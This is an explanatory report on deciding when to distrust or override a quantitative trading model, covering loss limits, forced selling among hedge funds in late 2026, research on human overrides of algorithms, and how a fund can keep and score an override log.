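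A specific fault can be much stronger evidence than returns. Suppose the validator rebuilds the input data and finds that the back-test used company accounts before their publication, a kind of fault she would find in 60% of dead models and 2% of sound ones. The finding multiplies the odds that the model is dead by 30, whereas a losing year multiplies them by about three. After a losing year, the finding raises the chance that the model is dead from 26% to 91%. Even after a profitable year the chance would be 66%, so the fund should act on the fault without waiting for losses. If she looks and finds nothing, the 26% falls to about 13%, which makes a week's investigation good value at $80,000 a day.

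### Rules fixed in advance

In *WARNING: Physics Envy May Be Hazardous To Your Wealth!* (2010), Lo and Mueller consider a strategy with an expected return of 65% a year and a volatility of 53% that loses 50% in its first year of trading. They call this loss well within normal bounds. That is generous, since on their figures it is 2.2 standard deviations below the expected return and would happen in about 1.5% of years. They accept that carrying on may be right, but say a rational person must now doubt the strategy a little more. Its managers or investors may also close it regardless of the statistics.

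Their remedy is to put protections outside the model, such as position-size limits and stop-losses (rules to sell after a set loss). They also suggest decision rules that, like the 80% threshold above, weigh the cost of betting on a wrong signal against that of ignoring a right one.

The main argument for fixing such rules in advance is that people decide badly while they are losing money. *Human vs. Machine*, a study of professional day-traders on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange, found that the human traders tended to sell their winning shares and keep their losing ones, which hurt their results. Trading algorithms showed almost none of this tendency. Aldridge and Krawciw argue that in a fund run on human judgment, someone has to respect a cap on borrowing under stress, while code can enforce it automatically. They don't think this makes algorithmic funds safer unless people also review and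 test the code.

A fixed limit can still be badly set. The table gives the average time before a model first falls 7.5% below its peak, if it trades continuously and its returns follow a bell curve:

| Yearly volatility | Sound model, Sharpe ratio 1.0 | Dead model |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 year | 7 months |
| 5% | 8 years | 2.3 years |
| 3% | 71 years | 6.3 years |

At 3% volatility, the limit separates sound models from dead ones fairly well. At the fictional fund's 10% volatility, the fund would have to close a sound model after about a year. A 15% limit would suit the fund better, since a sound model would take eight years on average to reach it and a dead one 2.3 years. However, clients may withdraw their money before the fund has lost $150 million.

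### Loss limits in October and November 2026

Multi-manager hedge funds divide their money among many independent teams and close the ones that lose. The Hindustan Times reported in November 2026 that many of these funds make a team start selling once it has lost more than 5%, and may shut it down after 7.5%. A team with holdings worth five times its capital reaches the 7.5% limit when those holdings fall by 1.5%.

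These limits protect the rest of the firm. Millennium, one of the largest such funds, had more than 340 teams in March 2025, according to Bloomberg's *Multistrategy Hedge Funds’ Haven Appeal Tested Amid Trump Trade War* (2025). If 340 teams had equal capital, closing one after a 7.5% loss would cost the firm about 0.02% of its capital. But teams don't have equal capital, and two of Millennium's teams lost about $900 million early that year, or 1.2% of the $75 billion the firm managed.

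The limits can also spread losses from one firm to another, even when both risk officers apply them correctly. Suppose a team loses 5% and has to sell, which lowers the prices of its shares by 0.5%. A team at another firm holds five times its capital in the same shares, so it loses 2.5%. If it had already lost 3%, it is now at 5.5% and has to sell too.

Something like this may have happened in October 2026, when investors lost confidence in spending on AI. On 22 October, all three hedge-fund strategies that Goldman Sachs tracks, including the systematic one, lost more than 1%, for the first time since the pandemic. Zhen and Sen's *Hedge fund returns worsen this week as tech selloff deepens* reports that, according to market participants, losses in crowded AI trades had forced funds to reduce their holdings. Stock-picking funds cut their positions that month by more than in any month for over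 a decade, according to Morgan Stanley figures reported in Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος's *Hedge funds* (2026). The consultancy PivotalPath also found a high and growing overlap among the ten largest multi-strategy funds, according to The Business Times' *Tech sell-off wipes out hedge fund gains, prompting layoffs and risk cuts* (2026).

The evidence that forced selling drove the market down is weaker for November. On 5 November the Nasdaq 100, an index of large, mostly technology companies, fell 6.4%, its biggest drop since March 2020 (cash.ch's *Marktchaos* (2026)). But by then hedge funds had little left to sell. According to UBS's data, they had sold more on six days in the previous month, so the Hindustan Times concluded that they were not to blame for the fall. Ken Griffin, who founded the hedge fund Citadel, doubts the forced-selling explanation altogether. Rubinstein (2026), in *متاعب صناديق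 التحوط تكشف مخاطر الأموال الساخنة*, quotes him joking that by such accounts the industry has cut its borrowing to zero 10,000 times in ten years. Griffin has an interest in this view, but his own firm is less exposed to forced selling than most, because about a third of its capital is locked in for two years at a time.

Citadel has also made money from other funds' forced sales. In July 2026 it bought a large part of Situational Awareness's AI shares as that fund was collapsing and later sold them at a profit, according to *Hedge fund of the year* (2026). Situational Awareness might have made some of that profit itself if it had borrowed less and could have waited to sell.

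The limits can also remove people just before prices recover. During the August 2024 turmoil, three multi-manager firms liquidated the positions of at least six traders or closed their teams. By the end of the month, Bloomberg's *BlueCrest, Millennium Pods Faced Quick Closure After Turmoil* (2024) noted that markets had largely recovered. Buying back too fast can be just as harmful. Before the US midterm elections in November 2026, many funds cut their risk heavily, then chased the next day's rally and were caught by the fall on 5 November.

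The fictional fund can keep the benefit of a limit and reduce these costs by cutting in stages, for example by a quarter at 10% below its peak and by half at 15%. The first cut should be automatic. Further cuts and any restart can wait for the investigation, provided the rule sets a deadline for deciding. Walleye, a $17 billion fund, had evidence from more than one bad month when it closed part of its share-trading business after losing 5.9% in October. Its chief executive told investors that its own share traders had lagged the outside managers it uses since 2023, according to Veja's *Walleye Capital perde 5,9% em outubro e devolve dinheiro a investidores* (2026).

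### Do overrides add value in funds?

No good public study compares a fund's returns with overrides to what its model would have earned without them. Harvey and colleagues compare human and systematic funds as a whole but don't examine individual overrides.

The closest thing to an experiment involved retail clients. The investor Joel Greenblatt sold accounts that bought shares from a list chosen by a simple formula. Clients could either let the firm trade the list on a schedule or choose from it themselves. Greenblatt (2012) reports in *Why Retail Investors Find it Tough to Beat the Market* that, over two years, the accounts traded by the firm returned 84.1%, those where clients chose the shares returned 59.4%, and the S&P 500 returned 62.7%.

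Greenblatt thinks the clients who ran their own accounts avoided companies with well-known problems, several of which became the biggest winners, and stopped following the formula after bad spells. The best-performing of these accounts belonged to a client who bought shares once and made no further trades. But clients chose their own type of account, and fewer than 10% ran their own. Some of those who did held cash while the market rose steeply, so part of the gap between their returns and those of the managed accounts comes from being out of the market, not from choosing the wrong shares. Greenblatt was also selling the managed accounts, so he had a financial interest in the comparison.

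Professionals can also get worse results by overriding a model. James Montier, a market strategist, built a model for choosing between types of asset, and overrode it when its output became optimistic and he was not. He told The Irish Times, in *Why thinking by numbers trumps intuition in investing*, that the model then did far better than he did for about 18 months. This is one person's account, and we hear less from people whose overrides worked.

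In November 2026 Engineers Gate, a quantitative hedge fund, dropped most of a team that combined models with human analysis of companies. The firm's head, Greg Eisner, wrote to clients that the team's results over 18 months hadn't been good enough, according to cash.ch. This is weak evidence against combining models with human analysis, because a team with a true Sharpe ratio of 1.0 has an 11% chance of losing money over 18 months, and nobody outside the firm knows how the models would have done alone.

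Managers have disagreed about how much human judgment belongs in a quantitative process. In *Challenges in Quantitative Equity Management* (2008), a survey published by the CFA Institute's research foundation, 68% of respondents rejected the idea that the best process adds human judgment to quantitative tools, and 26% accepted it. Two-thirds ran processes that left only 5–10% to human discretion or oversight. In Nomura's *survey results 2010* (2010), 79% of respondents thought discretion had a place in a quantitative process, which is a much weaker claim than saying the best process includes it. Both surveys measured opinions, not returns.

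The 2008 survey includes a useful distinction between oversight and overlays. Some managers cancel a trade when news the model lacks, such as a takeover rumour, makes it senseless, and they call this oversight. In an overlay, the manager changes the model's forecast because they disagree with it. One manager said an overlay would have been disastrous in the summer of 2007, when prices moved too fast for people to react.

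### Evidence from other kinds of forecasting

There is more research outside finance, and its findings are mostly similar. The Irish Times describes a review of 136 studies that compared simple models with experts on questions such as diagnosing heart attacks and predicting reoffending. The experts did better in only eight studies, and in those they always had more information than the model. Experts often did worse than the model even when they could see its answer before deciding.

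Extra information doesn't help everyone who has it. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges who receive risk scores for defendants, describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom beat the algorithm. When the researchers added facts from the case reports, such as homelessness and aggravating circumstances, and trained a model on them, it predicted the better judges' decisions more accurately than before and the worse judges' less accurately. This suggests that the better judges used the extra facts consistently, though the sample is small. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a study of college advisers who work with an algorithm, found suggestive evidence that students did better when advisers acted on what they learned in conversation.

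Experience doesn't guarantee good judgment about when to override. In *Algorithm aversion*, Collins summarises experiments by Logg and others in which professionals who forecast regularly relied less on an algorithm's advice than lay people did, and were less accurate as a result. The portfolio manager's confidence is therefore a poor reason to let her override more often.

The fund should still require the manager to name a fact that the model lacks, and it should also limit her overrides. *Budgeting Discretion* (2026) works out how someone with a fixed number of overrides should use them. An override used today can't be used on a better opportunity later, so the best policy is to wait for exceptional cases. If the fund allows 20 overrides a month out of about 4,000 orders, the manager has to choose the cases where her information matters most.

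It may also make sense to let her make small adjustments that don't count against the total. In experiments that Joseph Simmons described to Knowledge at Wharton, people were much more willing to use an algorithm's forecast when they could adjust it slightly, for example by changing a predicted grade average of 3.2 by up to 0.1. Letting her move any position by up to a tenth would change the portfolio very little and might make her less likely to abandon the model after a bad month.

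### Keeping and scoring an override log

The fund can add to the portfolio manager's existing review records to find out whether its overrides help. For each override, she adds the position the model recommended, the position she chose and the date the override expires. Without an expiry date, a temporary doubt about the pump maker can keep the company out of the portfolio for years. Nobody should be able to edit or delete an entry, because people remember their successful overrides better than their unsuccessful ones.

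The fund then compares its real portfolio with a simulated one that follows the untouched model. For a single override,

value added = (actual weight − model's weight) × the share's return relative to the average − extra trading cost

Suppose the model wanted to raise the pump maker from 0.3% to 0.5% of the fund, and the manager kept it at 0.3%. If the share then lags the average of the 1,000 shares by 6% over the month, her override earns the fund 0.2% × 6% of $1 billion, or $120,000, plus the cost of the trade she avoided. If the share beats the average by 6%, her override costs the fund $120,000. The sum of these entries should roughly match the difference between the real and simulated portfolios. If it doesn't, somebody has probably changed a position without logging it.

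Klement's *Should fund managers just stop touching their portfolios?* applies the same idea to whole funds by comparing a manager's trades with doing nothing. Klement points out that this comparison leaves managers few excuses. Outsiders have to estimate the difference from quarterly filings, which miss shares bought and sold within a quarter, but the fund has its own daily records.

The simulated portfolio needs the same trading costs as the real one, or it will overstate how well the model would have done without intervention. It should also keep running when the overseers halve the positions or stop the model, because otherwise they can't tell what the intervention cost or saved.

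Scoring overrides takes a long time, as judging the model does. If luck typically moves the result of an override by $160,000 either way, and the manager's overrides gain $20,000 on average, the fund needs about 400 of them to tell her skill from chance with the usual error rates. That would take 20 months at 20 overrides a month. Overrides made on the same day for the same reason count as roughly one, so removing 30 airlines and hotels in March 2020 would be a single decision, however much money it saved. The validator should report the total with and without the five largest results, because a few lucky gains can hide many small losses.

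Some overrides are meant to reduce risk rather than earn more. The validator can score these by comparing the volatility and drawdowns of the two portfolios. She should also group the entries by reason. If overrides based on a named fact make money and those based on a feeling about the market lose it, the fund can forbid the second kind.
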